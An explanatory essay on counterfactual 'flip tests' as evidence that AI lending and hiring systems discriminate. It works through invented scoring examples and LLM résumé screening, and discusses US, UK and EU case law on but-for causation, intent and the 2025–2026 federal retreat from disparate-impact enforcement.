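# Counterfactual flip tests on AI decision systems as evidence in discrimination law

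## What a flip test is and what discrimination law asks

A flip test checks whether an automated decision depends on a person's race, sex, age or another legally protected trait. A tester runs the same case through the system twice, changing only the trait or something that signals it, such as a first name, and compares the two decisions. A change from reject to accept is a flip. Lenders, employers, landlords and public agencies increasingly use software to sort applicants. Discrimination law in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union forbids them to turn someone away because of a protected trait, and a flip appears to show that they have done so. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how much a flip shows, partly because of the details of the test.

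### How the test runs

The easiest system to test is a scoring model. Each applicant is one row in a table, with columns such as income, debts and missed payments. The model turns the row into a score and compares it with a cut-off. For example, a hypothetical lender's model approves anyone with 600 points or more. One column records whether the applicant belongs to group A or group B, and the model subtracts 4 points from everyone in group B.

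A model gives an applicant from group B a score of 597 and rejects her. The tester copies her row, changes B to A, leaves every other column the same and submits the copy. The model gives the copy a score of 601 and approves it, so her case is a flip. Another applicant from group B has a score of 580. The same test raises his score to 584, but the model still rejects him, so his case is not a flip even though the change of group also added 4 points to his score.

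Now run the test on 1,000 applicants from group B, of whom the model rejects 400:

| Applicants in group B | Score with the deduction | Score without it | Decision with the deduction | Decision without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 or more | 604 or more | Approve | Approve |
| 12 | 596 to 599 | 600 to 603 | Reject | Approve |
| 388 | 595 or less | 599 or less | Reject | Reject |

The flip rate is the share of tested cases in which the decision changes, in either direction. Here, 12 of 1,000 decisions flip, so the rate is 1.2%. Dividing by the 400 rejections instead would give 3%, so a flip rate means little unless the tester states which cases it covers.

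A language model that screens résumés has no column for race, so the tester has to signal race through the text. She writes an instruction that contains the job description and tells the model to answer "interview" or "reject". She then makes two copies of a résumé that are identical except for the name, which is Greg on one and Jamal on the other. If the email address contains the name, she changes that too. She submits each copy in a fresh session, so that the first answer cannot influence the second, and records both answers. She repeats the test with other résumés, other jobs and many other names, because the model may react to a particular name for reasons other than race.

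This version of the test is messier in two ways. A name is only a cue to race, and it may signal other things too. Language models also usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same résumé can get a different answer on a second run. The rate at which this happens is called the instability floor, and the flip rate has to exceed it.

When the tester changes names, flips also tend to go in both directions, so the signed gap is useful alongside the flip rate. The signed gap is the number of flips favouring one group minus the number favouring the other, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose the tester runs 1,000 pairs and 50 flip, 30 in favour of the white-sounding name and 20 in favour of the Black-sounding one. The flip rate is 5%, and the signed gap is (30 − 20) / 1,000, or 1%.

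The signed gap equals the difference between the two acceptance rates, because pairs that get the same answer twice add equally to both rates and cancel out. So an auditor who reports that the model invited 41% of the "white" résumés and 40% of the "Black" ones has reported the signed gap but not the flip rate. With 25 flips each way, the acceptance rates would match even though 50 pairs had received different answers. For the invented lender, the signed gap and the flip rate are both 1.2% because all 12 flips go the same way.

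Nobody can run a flip test on a hiring manager, who will remember the first résumé when the second arrives. In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Kim and Eisler (2026) argue that an algorithm is different because it is a fixed process that anyone with access can run again on altered inputs, while the reasoning of a human gatekeeper is "the original black box". To show the scale this allows, they cite work by An, Huang, Lin and Tai, who had prominent language models evaluate about 361,000 résumés. Kim and Eisler sometimes write as if algorithms were perfectly consistent, which is too strong for a language model judging one résumé. But they concede that individual outputs vary, and for language models they rely on the pattern across a population.

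### Treatment, impact and the words "because of"

American law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face falls more heavily on one group without sufficient justification.

The leading disparate-impact case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither had much to do with performing the job. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still held that the requirements violated Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment.

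Congress wrote disparate impact claims into Title VII in 1991. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity". If it does, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve it equally well with less disparate impact.

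The invented lender's model has an explicit column for group membership, which makes it easy to describe in terms of disparate treatment. Real lenders rarely build such models. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) describes a more likely case, in which a lender's default-prediction model has no information on race but does have data on where applicants shop, where they bank and which census tract they live in. These features help to predict default partly because segregation and inherited wealth have tied them to race. They are proxies, meaning formally neutral features that carry information about the trait. Because the model has no race column to switch, a flip test would produce no flips, even though the racial disparity would still be there. Only disparate impact clearly covers a case like that, unless someone chose the proxy on purpose.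 For example, an employer who screened out people with grey hair in order to avoid older workers would be engaging in disparate treatment.

The key statutory words for disparate treatment are causal. Title VII forbids discrimination against an individual "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which governs lending, uses "on the basis of" and "because". The Supreme Court has generally taken such phrases to require a but-for cause, meaning a factor without which the outcome would not have happened. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Court described the but-for test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes, which is close to how a flip test works.

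The Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that gives legal advice to the rest of the executive branch, took a narrow view of discrimination in lending in 2026. Yet its opinion, *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), closely describes a flip test when it observes that a decision made without regard to a protected trait "would come out the same way even if that characteristic were different". For support, the office cited a Supreme Court case in which but-for causation exists when changing an input changes the outcome. But in the same passage it wrote that the trait must be "a conscious factor in the creditor's decision". A flip test directly examines the input and the outcome, but it is much less clear that the test has any bearing on conscious use of the trait.

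British and European law use similar categories under different names. Section 13 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 defines direct discrimination, the closest equivalent to disparate treatment, as treating a person less favourably than one treats *or would treat* others because of a protected characteristic. Section 19 covers indirect discrimination, where a provision, criterion or practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the defendant cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. EU directives make the same distinction, usually with "on grounds of" in place of "because of".

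British and European law differ from American law in two ways that matter for flip tests. First, their definitions include a comparison with another person, who may be hypothetical, and a flip test appears to create such a person. Second, direct discrimination has no general defence of justification, apart from age and some specific exceptions, so the availability of that defence can depend on which category a flip falls into.

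### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Until 2025, an American regulator worried about a biased model could often compare outcomes by group and ask the company to justify the gap, without examining what inside the model caused it. Federal agencies have now largely abandoned this approach.

The change began on 23 April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order required all agencies to deprioritise enforcement of disparate-impact rules and the administration to reassess pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments that relied on the theory. The Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces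 Title VII, then dropped the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims "in any context".

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers anyone who receives federal money, including schools, hospitals and police forces. The Department of Justice (2025) then amended its Title VI rules, effective 10 December, deleting among other things a ban on methods of administration that "have the effect of" discriminating. The deletion matters because only the government could enforce these rules after the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs could not sue under them. The Education Department rescinded its own disparate-impact rule in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds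 disparate impact rule*, 2026).

In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel issued two opinions. The one on employment, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), challenges guidelines from 1978 that treat a hiring test with a disparate impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. The office objected that employers who fear liability for unequal results will start adjusting decisions by race to avoid those results. Its main example was New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The office concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional, and that disparate impact can be used only to uncover practices that probably hide intentional discrimination.

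It therefore set three limits. First, an employer's justification need only be rational or helpful to a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumed to be job-related. Second, the plaintiff must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity. Third, the plaintiff must identify an equally effective alternative with less impact. The second and third limits resemble a strict form of existing law. The first is the drastic one, because almost any screening model that predicts something relevant to the job would satisfy it.

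In its opinion on lending, dated 12 June, the office went further. It concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims at all, because the Act, unlike Title VII with its phrase "otherwise adversely affect", does not refer to the consequences of a lender's actions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had already reached the same result by regulation. Its rule of 22 April 2026 removed the "effects test" from the lending regulations, effective 21 July, as described in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

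Title VII's own disparate-impact provision, section 2000e-2(k), is still law. The Office of Legal Counsel proposed reading it narrowly rather than striking it down. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the opinion is neither a court ruling nor legislation and binds only the EEOC. Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII and state law, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes, and some are doing so over AI. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants, a federal court allowed disparate-impact claims to proceed in 2024 and gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action in 2025.

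In housing, lower courts are still bound by the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Inclusive Communities*, which recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Lending is the least settled area. By the Office of Legal Counsel's own account, several appeals courts have assumed that disparate-impact claims exist in lending, but none has squarely held that they do. Advocacy groups and companies have sued over the new lending rule, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) lists a provider of services for detecting bias in credit models among the challengers. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the written arguments will not be complete until 12 January 2027.

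It is hard to say how long the retreat will last. Kim and Eisler observe that a later administration can overrule the June opinions. Banks and colleagues worry more about the Supreme Court, whose increasingly colour-blind reading of the Constitution could invalidate laws that require attention to group outcomes, whoever is president.

Disparate treatment is the one theory that all sides still accept, and the administration's lawyers insist on it. A regulator, or a plaintiff who cannot count on a regulator, therefore has a strong reason to look for evidence that a model treats people differently because of a protected trait. A flip test produces something that at least resembles such evidence, without requiring access to the model's internals or proof of what its developers intended. That is a considerable advantage if Banks and colleagues are right that the usual search for discriminatory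 intent becomes "unworkable, if not incoherent" for AI systems.

Bloomberg Government reported in June that the Title VII opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing hiring tools for unintentional bias, since the opinion treats attention to racial outcomes as part of the problem. Checking that a swapped name changes nothing is probably easier for employers to defend on the administration's own terms, because the test is meant to make race irrelevant.

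The flip test still does not replace disparate impact. The lender that Banks and colleagues describe, which uses data on retailers and census tracts, would pass a test that switched only race. Its rejected applicants would also have lost the regulators most likely to take up their case.

### Four questions about a flip

The disputes over what a flip proves come down to four questions, and the invented lender is enough to raise most of them.

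Does a flip show causation in the legal sense? Changing B to A changes the decision for 12 of the 400 rejected applicants. For the other 388, it changes only the score, although the model applied the same deduction to them.

If the law also requires intent, the 12 flips can't establish it. They would be identical whether an executive ordered the deduction or the model derived it from old loan files without anyone at the lender knowing until the tester arrived.

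The comparison is also open to challenge. Changing only the group letter in an applicant's row creates a hypothetical applicant who is otherwise identical. Real members of groups A and B may differ in income, address and schooling, partly because of how other people have treated them, so the hypothetical applicant may not be the right person to compare a claimant with.

A flip can result from random variation between runs rather than from the changed attribute. The lender's model gives the same row the same score every time, so repeating the test would produce the same 12 flips. A language model that rejected Jamal and invited Greg might have rejected Greg on another run.

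## The view that a flip proves but-for causation

The boldest view of flip tests is that a flip is exactly what the law means by causation. On this view, if the tester changes only the protected trait and the decision changes, the trait was a but-for cause of the decision. The best support for this view comes from the Supreme Court, which has framed the causal question in nearly the same way since 1978.

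### The Supreme Court's "simple test"

Clayton County, Georgia, fired Gerald Bostock from his job as a child welfare advocate soon after he joined a gay softball league, and he sued for sex discrimination. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that firing someone merely for being gay or transgender violates Title VII.

Justice Gorsuch, who wrote the majority opinion, got there by means of a swap. Take two employees who are both attracted to men, and who are the same in every way that matters to the employer except that one is a man and the other a woman. If the employer fires only the man, his sex is a but-for cause of the firing. Gorsuch then gave two descriptions of a violation and treated them as equivalent. In one, the employer intentionally relies in part on the employee's sex. In the other, changing the employee's sex "would have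 yielded a different choice by the employer". A flip test measures something very close to the second description. (Opponents of this view put their weight on "intentionally" in the first.)

The Supreme Court used the same swap before *Bostock*, in *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978). The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made each woman pay 14.84% more into its pension fund than a comparable man, because women live longer on average and so their pensions cost more. The majority asked whether the department had treated a person in a way that "but for that person's sex would be different". It called this a simple test and held that the department had failed it.

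The department applied a formula, so anyone could have run a flip test on it by hand. A woman who paid $114.84 a month would have paid $100 if her file had listed her as a man.

*Manhart* is probably the more useful of the two cases for predictive models, because the department's generalisation was true. Suppose the invented lender's model makes its 4-point deduction because people in group B default slightly more often, even after accounting for income, debts and missed payments. The lender will argue that the deduction makes its predictions more accurate. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from the department because many individual women would die as early as the average man. The majority added that an employer may not use a forbidden classification to predict individual risk, just as it may not use one to predict individual performance.

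Chief Justice Burger dissented on this point. He argued that nobody can know in advance when a particular employee will die, so a pension plan has to rely on group statistics, and that the department had really based its charge on longevity. A lender could make much the same argument about default. The majority answered that the department had calculated the 14.84% from sex alone. That answer doesn't apply in quite the same way to a model that uses dozens of other features, but it does apply to the deduction for group B, which depends only on the group letter.

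### Naming another cause

If the applicant with 597 points had lost 10 points for a missed payment, the lender could give the more natural reply that it rejected her for the missed payment. In a sense this would be true, because without it she would have had 607 points and a loan.

But an event can have several but-for causes. The Supreme Court gave the example of a car accident that happens because one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn. The collision would not have happened if either driver had avoided their mistake, so each mistake is a but-for cause. Likewise, the rejected applicant would have got the loan without the missed payment, and she would also have got it without the deduction for group B. Proof that the missed payment was a but-for cause therefore doesn't show that the deduction wasn't one too.

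National Law Review's *'But-For' Causation Under Bostock* frames the issue as whether the trait must be "the" but-for cause or only "a" but-for cause. *Bostock* held that "a" but-for cause is enough. Gorsuch pointed out that Congress has written "solely" into other statutes and could have done so in Title VII. His opinion also relied on a 1971 case about a company that refused to hire women with young children but hired men with young children. The company argued unsuccessfully that its policy depended on parenthood as well as sex, and that it favoured women overall.

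The dissenters thought this approach to causation was wooden and literal. Gorsuch replied that it is the law, whatever one calls it. The literal approach helps anyone relying on a flip test, because they do not have to show that the protected trait was important. If the trait lowers a credit score by only four points out of 600, it is still a but-for cause of rejection for anyone who missed the cut-off by four points or fewer.

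*Bostock* also deals with decision-makers who never learn the applicant's trait. Gorsuch gave the example of an employer whose job application form has a single box to tick if the applicant is "either black or Catholic", and who rejects everyone who ticks it. He considered it obvious that this employer breaks the law, even without knowing any particular applicant's race.

A careless flip test would miss this violation because the form has no race field to switch. To run the test properly, the tester has to ask how a Black applicant who is not Catholic would have filled in the form if he had been white. Because the box is defined by race and religion, he would have left it empty, so she must empty it. The example does not make every proxy a but-for case. White people can also live in a particular census tract, for instance, so changing the applicant's race does not by itself change his address.

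### Where a but-for cause is compulsory

Title VII gives workers an easier alternative, the motivating-factor test, which does not require that the trait changed the outcome. Several other laws lack this alternative, so a flip is especially valuable for claims under them.

One of them is section 1981, a civil rights law from 1866 that gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". It covers race discrimination in lending as well as employment. The leading case is *Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020) (text at FindLaw, 2024). Byron Allen, a Black entrepreneur, owned seven television channels that the cable company Comcast declined to carry. Comcast cited weak demand and limited bandwidth. Allen's company said these were pretexts, and an appeals court let the case go ahead because race might have played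 "some role" in the decision.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that standard. The plaintiff must show what would have happened if he had been white, and he carries that burden from the first complaint to the end of the trial. This was hard for Allen's company to show because it could not offer Comcast the same seven channels under a white owner. An applicant rejected by a scoring model could run the equivalent test in a few seconds if she had access to the model.

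The Court had already required but-for causation for age claims in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009) and for Title VII retaliation claims in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013). Both kinds of claim need a slightly different test. Age is a number, so the tester has to choose what to change it to. A model that rejects a 58-year-old might also reject her at 55 but accept her at 35. The tester also has to change graduation dates and anything else that reveals her age. In a retaliation case, the tester changes the record of what the employee did rather than a protected trait. If a model reads personnel files to recommend promotions, the tester would delete the record that the employee once complained about discrimination and see whether the recommendation changed.

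Members of majority groups can use flips too. Some federal appeals courts, including the one that covers Ohio, used to require extra evidence from them before a Title VII claim could proceed. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman who said her employer had favoured gay colleagues, challenged this rule. The Supreme Court unanimously struck it down, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). Justice Jackson reasoned that Title VII protects every "individual" and makes no distinction between majority and minority, in a passage quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Protects Majority Groups From Discrimination*.

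The number of possible claims therefore depends on the total number of flips rather than the signed gap. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs of résumés, 30 flips favoured the white-sounding name and 20 the Black-sounding one, so the signed gap was 1%. But if each pair came from a real applicant whom the model had rejected under one name and would have accepted under the other, all 50 applicants would have some basis for a claim, provided that the flips were not just random variation. The employer couldn't offset the 20 flips against the 30. In an example from *Bostock*, an employer who fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine breaks the law in both cases, even though it treats men and women about equally.

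Age is an exception. In *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the federal age discrimination statute does not stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones, so a flip counts only if the system favours the younger worker.

### Why software suits the test

Nobody can re-run a manager's decision, so courts have to infer but-for causation from how he treated other people, what he said and whether his explanation is credible.

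Even if the manager is honest, he may not know why he made the decision. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) review psychological research in which people did not know why they had made a choice and constructed their reasons afterwards. They argue that with a screening algorithm, one can find out how the decision on any candidate would have differed if a particular feature had been different.

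They also explain why the tester does not need to read the code. In general, they say, it is mathematically impossible to work out what an algorithm will do by studying its instructions, however expert the reader, and the only way to find out is to run it. So even an engineer with full access to the model would have to do much the same thing as an outsider running a flip test.

Kim and Eisler add that algorithms are "flat", meaning that they have no competing motives. A hiring manager's judgement mixes explicit criteria with mood, fatigue, office culture and bias, and any of these might have produced the rejection. However, their argument is about disparate impact. They want a plaintiff to run a model over a whole population and compare the results by group, which reveals little about any one person. Extending the argument to disparate treatment means applying it to a single applicant with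 a single change. This seems reasonable for a scoring model but less so for a language model, whose individual answers vary from run to run.

The test also has to reproduce the original decision. If a lender rejected someone in March and updated its model in June, a flip in September is evidence about the wrong model. Testing a hiring system that ranks applicants against each other also requires the other applications from that round. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require companies to store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and make it available for experiments. They warn that without such rules, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

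### Using a flip to contest a decision

A rejected applicant may care more about getting the decision withdrawn than about a lawsuit. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. To help them do so, computer scientists have proposed "counterfactual explanations", such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher".

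Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, say that a decision is contestable when the person knows enough to have a basis for demanding that it be revoked. They distinguish this from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time. A flip on race is useless as recourse because the applicant can't act on it, but it gives her very strong grounds for contesting the decision. If the applicant with 597 points learned that she would have been approved as a member of group A, she would have an obvious reason to demand that the lender reverse its decision, though whether the lender must do so depends on the law.

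But she might never learn it. Huang and Grote are pessimistic about counterfactual explanations as companies now use them, because the explanations are poor at revealing many kinds of error. Discrimination seems to be one of these. The software that writes an explanation typically searches for a small change to the input that would reverse the decision. For this applicant, it might find that she would have been approved if she had owed $300 less. Her rejection has several but-for causes, so that explanation would be true even though it leaves out the group letter.

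Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. An applicant could then ask about her own case with her group changed, which would amount to a flip test.

### The 12 and the 388

If A and B are racial groups and the model's output is the invented lender's decision, then race was a but-for cause of the 12 rejections that flip when the deduction is removed, which satisfies section 1981's causal requirement.

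The other 388 rejected applicants lost the same 4 points, but they can't say that they lost a loan because of their race.

This looks arbitrary, and how arbitrary it is depends on what counts as the outcome. So far the outcome has been approval or rejection. If the lender also charged a lower interest rate to anyone with 700 points or more, approved applicants with scores from 696 to 699 would pay more because they belong to group B, but a test that recorded only approvals would count them as unaffected. If the rate changed with every point, all 600 approved applicants would pay extra, much like the women in *Manhart*.

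The 388 may also have an argument that the higher bar is itself a violation, apart from any lost loan. An applicant from group B needs 604 points on the rest of her record to get a loan, while an applicant from group A needs 600. All 1,000 applicants from group B faced that higher bar because of their race. In *Comcast*, the majority declined to say whether section 1981 protects the process of making a contract or only the final result. Justice Ginsburg wrote separately that it covers every stage. Otherwise, she wrote, a lender could ask white borrowers for one reference letter and Black borrowers for five. Requiring four extra points seems little different from requiring four extra letters. If her reading prevails, the 388 could show but-for causation after all, but their injury would be the higher bar, and they would still struggle to recover the value of a loan.

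### When the model does not have the last word

The view's weakest assumption is that the model's output is the decision. A flip shows what caused the output, whereas the test in *Bostock* is whether there would have been a different choice "by the employer". Employers and lenders often put a person or another piece of software between the model and the final decision.

Suppose a loan officer checks the documents of everyone the model approves and rejects anyone whose income she cannot confirm. Three of the 12 applicants have income that nobody can confirm. Changing B to A makes the model approve them, but the officer then rejects them, so they still would not have got a loan. Only the other nine have a but-for case over the loan itself.

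It is easy to count to nine because the officer follows a fixed rule. If she uses her own judgement, the tester again has to guess what a human would have done. The best available evidence may be her record. Kleinberg and colleagues note that in mixed systems, proper record-keeping shows each case in which a human overrode the algorithm. If the records show that officers turn down 30% of the applicants whom the model approves, each of the 12 had roughly a 70% chance of getting a loan without the deduction. A civil plaintiff normally has to prove her case on the balance of probabilities, so all 12 might succeed if the court accepts a bare statistic about an individual, even though three or four of them would probably have been turned down.

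In hiring, a flip usually can't prove that the candidate would have got the job. A model might pick 100 people for interview, and the employer might hire 10 of them. A candidate whose rejection flips to an interview has lost about a 10% chance of the job, which is far too low to prove that she would have been hired. She can still prove that she lost the interview. Title VII also forbids employers to classify applicants in ways that tend to deprive them of employment opportunities because of a protected trait, so she has a good argument that losing the interview is all she needs to prove.

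Later stages can also create but-for cases that the flip test misses. The lender's officer might review every rejected applicant with 582 points or more and approve some of them. The man with 580 points would not get this review. Without the deduction he would have had 584 points, and she might have approved him. The model rejects him in both runs, so the test records no flip, yet he may have lost the loan because of his race.

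Finally, suppose that the officer is herself prejudiced and turns down people from group B whenever she can. The lender could then argue that the model's deduction made no difference, because the officer would have rejected the 12 anyway. That is correct about the model, but under *Comcast* the question is what would have happened if the applicant had been white, and a white applicant would have faced neither the deduction nor the officer's prejudice. To answer it, a tester would have to change the applicant's race at every stage of the process. The tester can do this for the model by editing one letter, but for the officer would need older kinds of evidence, such as how the officer treated similar applicants from group A.

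## The view that a flip is not enough without human intent

The invented lender might concede that 12 applicants would have received loans without its 4-point deduction, but still deny that it discriminated. It would say that disparate treatment means intentional discrimination, that software has no intentions, and that nobody at the lender wanted the deduction or knew about it. On this view, a flip proves causation, but the plaintiff must also prove intent.

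The Supreme Court has given this view considerable support. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), it called proof of discriminatory motive critical to a disparate-treatment claim, but added that courts can sometimes infer the motive from the difference in treatment itself. The Court also requires a discriminatory purpose for claims against the government under the Equal Protection Clause.

### Software without a purpose

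Many scholars who describe this obstacle are unhappy about it. Banks and colleagues write that AI systems have no intent to discriminate and are too opaque for their behaviour to reveal what any human intended. They therefore want stronger disparate impact law. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that rules requiring intent might immunize people who use AI.

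Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, describes a judge who uses an AI system to help him sentence offenders. The system learned from past sentences, some of them racially biased, and it gives great weight to zip codes, which correlate with race. A defendant can show that the recommendations are harsher on Black people, but he also has to prove discriminatory intent. The judge had none, because he only followed the recommendations, and the system can't have any. Learning that zip code was the third or fourth most important factor overall wouldn't help the defendant much, since a factor that decides one case may make no difference in another. Bathaee concludes that the intent test in effect immunises whoever uses the AI.

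A flip test would remove one of these difficulties. If the defendant's lawyer can change his zip code and rerun the system, she can find out whether the zip code decided his case, even if the system is opaque, but she still won't know what anyone intended.

A court that required human intent would also have to decide whose intent matters. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, lists several candidates, including the people whose decisions make up the training data, the developers who selected the data and tested the system, and the users. A loan officer whose decisions from the 1990s are in the training data may well have meant to discriminate, but he did not know of today's applicant. The developers and the lender are easier to sue, but they may not have intended to discriminate.

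Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that this apparent impasse comes from a mistake about what intent is. They say that in contract, tort, corporate and criminal law, intent has never been a simple report on someone's state of mind, and courts routinely infer or impute it. This is a good answer to the claim that software can't have intent simply because it has no mind, since corporations don't have minds either. But courts usually base a corporation's intent on an employee's, and the lender's defence is that no employee had the required intent.

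### Discrimination without ill will

The main reply is that a plaintiff doesn't need to prove a bad motive when the rule itself sorts people by a protected trait. Lawyers call such a rule facially discriminatory. The leading case is *International Union, UAW v. Johnson Controls, Inc.* (1991).

Making batteries at Johnson Controls exposed employees to lead, which can harm a fetus. In 1982 the company barred women from jobs involving lead unless they had medical proof that they could not have children. It did not restrict men, despite evidence that lead damages male reproduction too. The lower courts treated the policy as neutral because its purpose seemed benign. Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, held that facial discrimination "does not depend on why the employer discriminates" but on the explicit terms of the rule. He also found that the policy failed the "simple test" from *Manhart*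 because fertile men could choose to take the job but fertile women could not.

After the ruling, the company could defend itself only by showing that sex was a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning roughly that the job itself required workers of one sex. Title VII offers this narrow defence for religion, sex and national origin but not for race, so an employer whose hiring model openly deducted points for race could not use it.

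*Johnson Controls* clearly removes the need for ill will, but it may not remove the need for a human choice, because the company's managers wrote the policy and knew whom it excluded. How much this matters for a model depends on how the trait gets into the decision.

### A column, a name and a census tract

Suppose the invented lender's model learned the deduction from old loan files and nobody noticed. The lender still gave the model a column for group membership and let the model use it. The deduction applies to everyone in group B and nobody in group A, and an engineer could state it in one sentence. *Johnson Controls* seems to cover this case fairly clearly.

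Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, whom Bathaee quotes, think that algorithms that include protected traits as variables will rarely trigger heightened constitutional scrutiny without an explicit showing of intent or animus. But they were writing about government agencies under the Constitution, while *Johnson Controls* interprets Title VII.

The résumé model is a harder case. The employer told it to compare each résumé with the job description and said nothing about race. When the model processes the name Jamal, a pattern in its calculations that tracks race lowers the applicant's chance of an interview. A manager who did the same thing would be committing ordinary disparate treatment, even though the form had no box for race, but the manager's own reasoning would supply the intent. The model has no rule with "explicit terms", unless that phrase covers a pattern among billions of numbers that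 nobody wrote and that is hard to interpret.

Banks and colleagues doubt that a flip can be enough without human intent, because the Supreme Court defines racial classification so formally. They cite *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), in which a prosecutor removed Latino jurors because he doubted that they would accept the official interpreter's version of Spanish testimony. A plurality accepted this reason as race-neutral, although it might well exclude more Latinos than other people. Justice O'Connor added that a reason can correlate very closely with race and still not be "based on race".

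*Hernandez* differs somewhat from the case of a résumé-screening model, though, because the prosecutor gave a reason other than race and the courts believed him. If a model consistently rejects Jamal, Darnell and Tyrone and invites Greg, Brad and Todd on identical résumés, the employer still has to offer another reason. It could argue that the model reacts to the social class that the names suggest, but it would need evidence for that.

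The reply doesn't help against the lender that uses census tracts and shopping data. A tester might find that an applicant would have got the loan if she had lived in another tract, but that shows only that her address caused the rejection. She would normally still need disparate impact law. American law does treat a few features as equivalent to a protected trait. For example, a statute passed by Congress makes pregnancy discrimination count as sex discrimination, and Blackmun relied on it in *Johnson Controls*.

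### Keeping a model after finding flips

Suppose an employer runs a flip test on its résumé model and finds that applicants with Black-sounding names lose interviews more often than random variation can explain. If the employer keeps the model to save money, it can no longer say that it didn't know about the disparity.

Knowledge alone may not be enough under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts considered qualified veterans for civil service jobs ahead of everyone else. Helen Feeney, a state employee, passed several exams for better jobs but each time ranked below male veterans with lower scores. The preference overwhelmingly favoured men, and legislators could easily foresee this, but the Court upheld it. It held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing or reaffirming a course of action at least partly "because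 of" its adverse effects on a group, not merely "in spite of" them.

The Ninth Circuit's *AFSCME v. State of Washington* (1985) is closer to the employer's situation because the defendant had tested itself. In 1974 Washington State commissioned a study of its own pay that compared 62 mostly female job classifications with 59 mostly male ones. The study found that the state paid about 20% less for the mostly female jobs than for mostly male jobs of comparable worth. The state ran similar studies in 1976 and 1980 but did not pass legislation for a new pay system until 1983. Two unions sued over the delay and won at trial. The appeals court reversed, holding that awareness of the adverse effect did not amount to intent. It also thought employers deserved credit rather than a penalty for commissioning such studies.

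The employer with the résumé model will say that it, too, acted in spite of what it found, but a flip test would have produced no flips in either of these cases. A man with Feeney's scores and no military service would have ranked where she did, and a man in one of Washington's mostly female jobs earned the same as a woman in that job. In *Johnson Controls*, by contrast, changing a worker's sex would have changed the decision.

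The difference matters because *Feeney* sets out two steps. A court first asks whether the classification is neutral, or whether it is overtly or covertly based on the trait. The court reaches the second step, whether the decision-maker wanted the adverse effects, only if the classification is neutral. The contrast between "because of" and "in spite of" belongs to this second step. A consistent flip is evidence at the first step, since it suggests that the model does not treat the trait neutrally. An employer that knows this and keeps the model has chosen to keep applying a rule that depends on race, and saving money does not excuse that choice any more than protecting unborn children does.

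This seems the better reading of *Feeney*, but a court could reject it. The court might treat the employer's neutral instruction as the rule and the flips as one of its effects. It might also conclude from the Supreme Court's phrase "covertly designed" that a covert classification requires a person who is hiding something.

Even then, the test results could help prove purpose. *Discriminatory Intent Reconsidered* (2010) describes courts treating the foreseeability of harm as evidence of purpose, and quotes the legal scholar Sheila Foster's observation that some decisions virtually ignore *Feeney*'s narrow definition. But *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* reports that the Supreme Court has become less willing to infer intent from effects.

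### The incentive not to look

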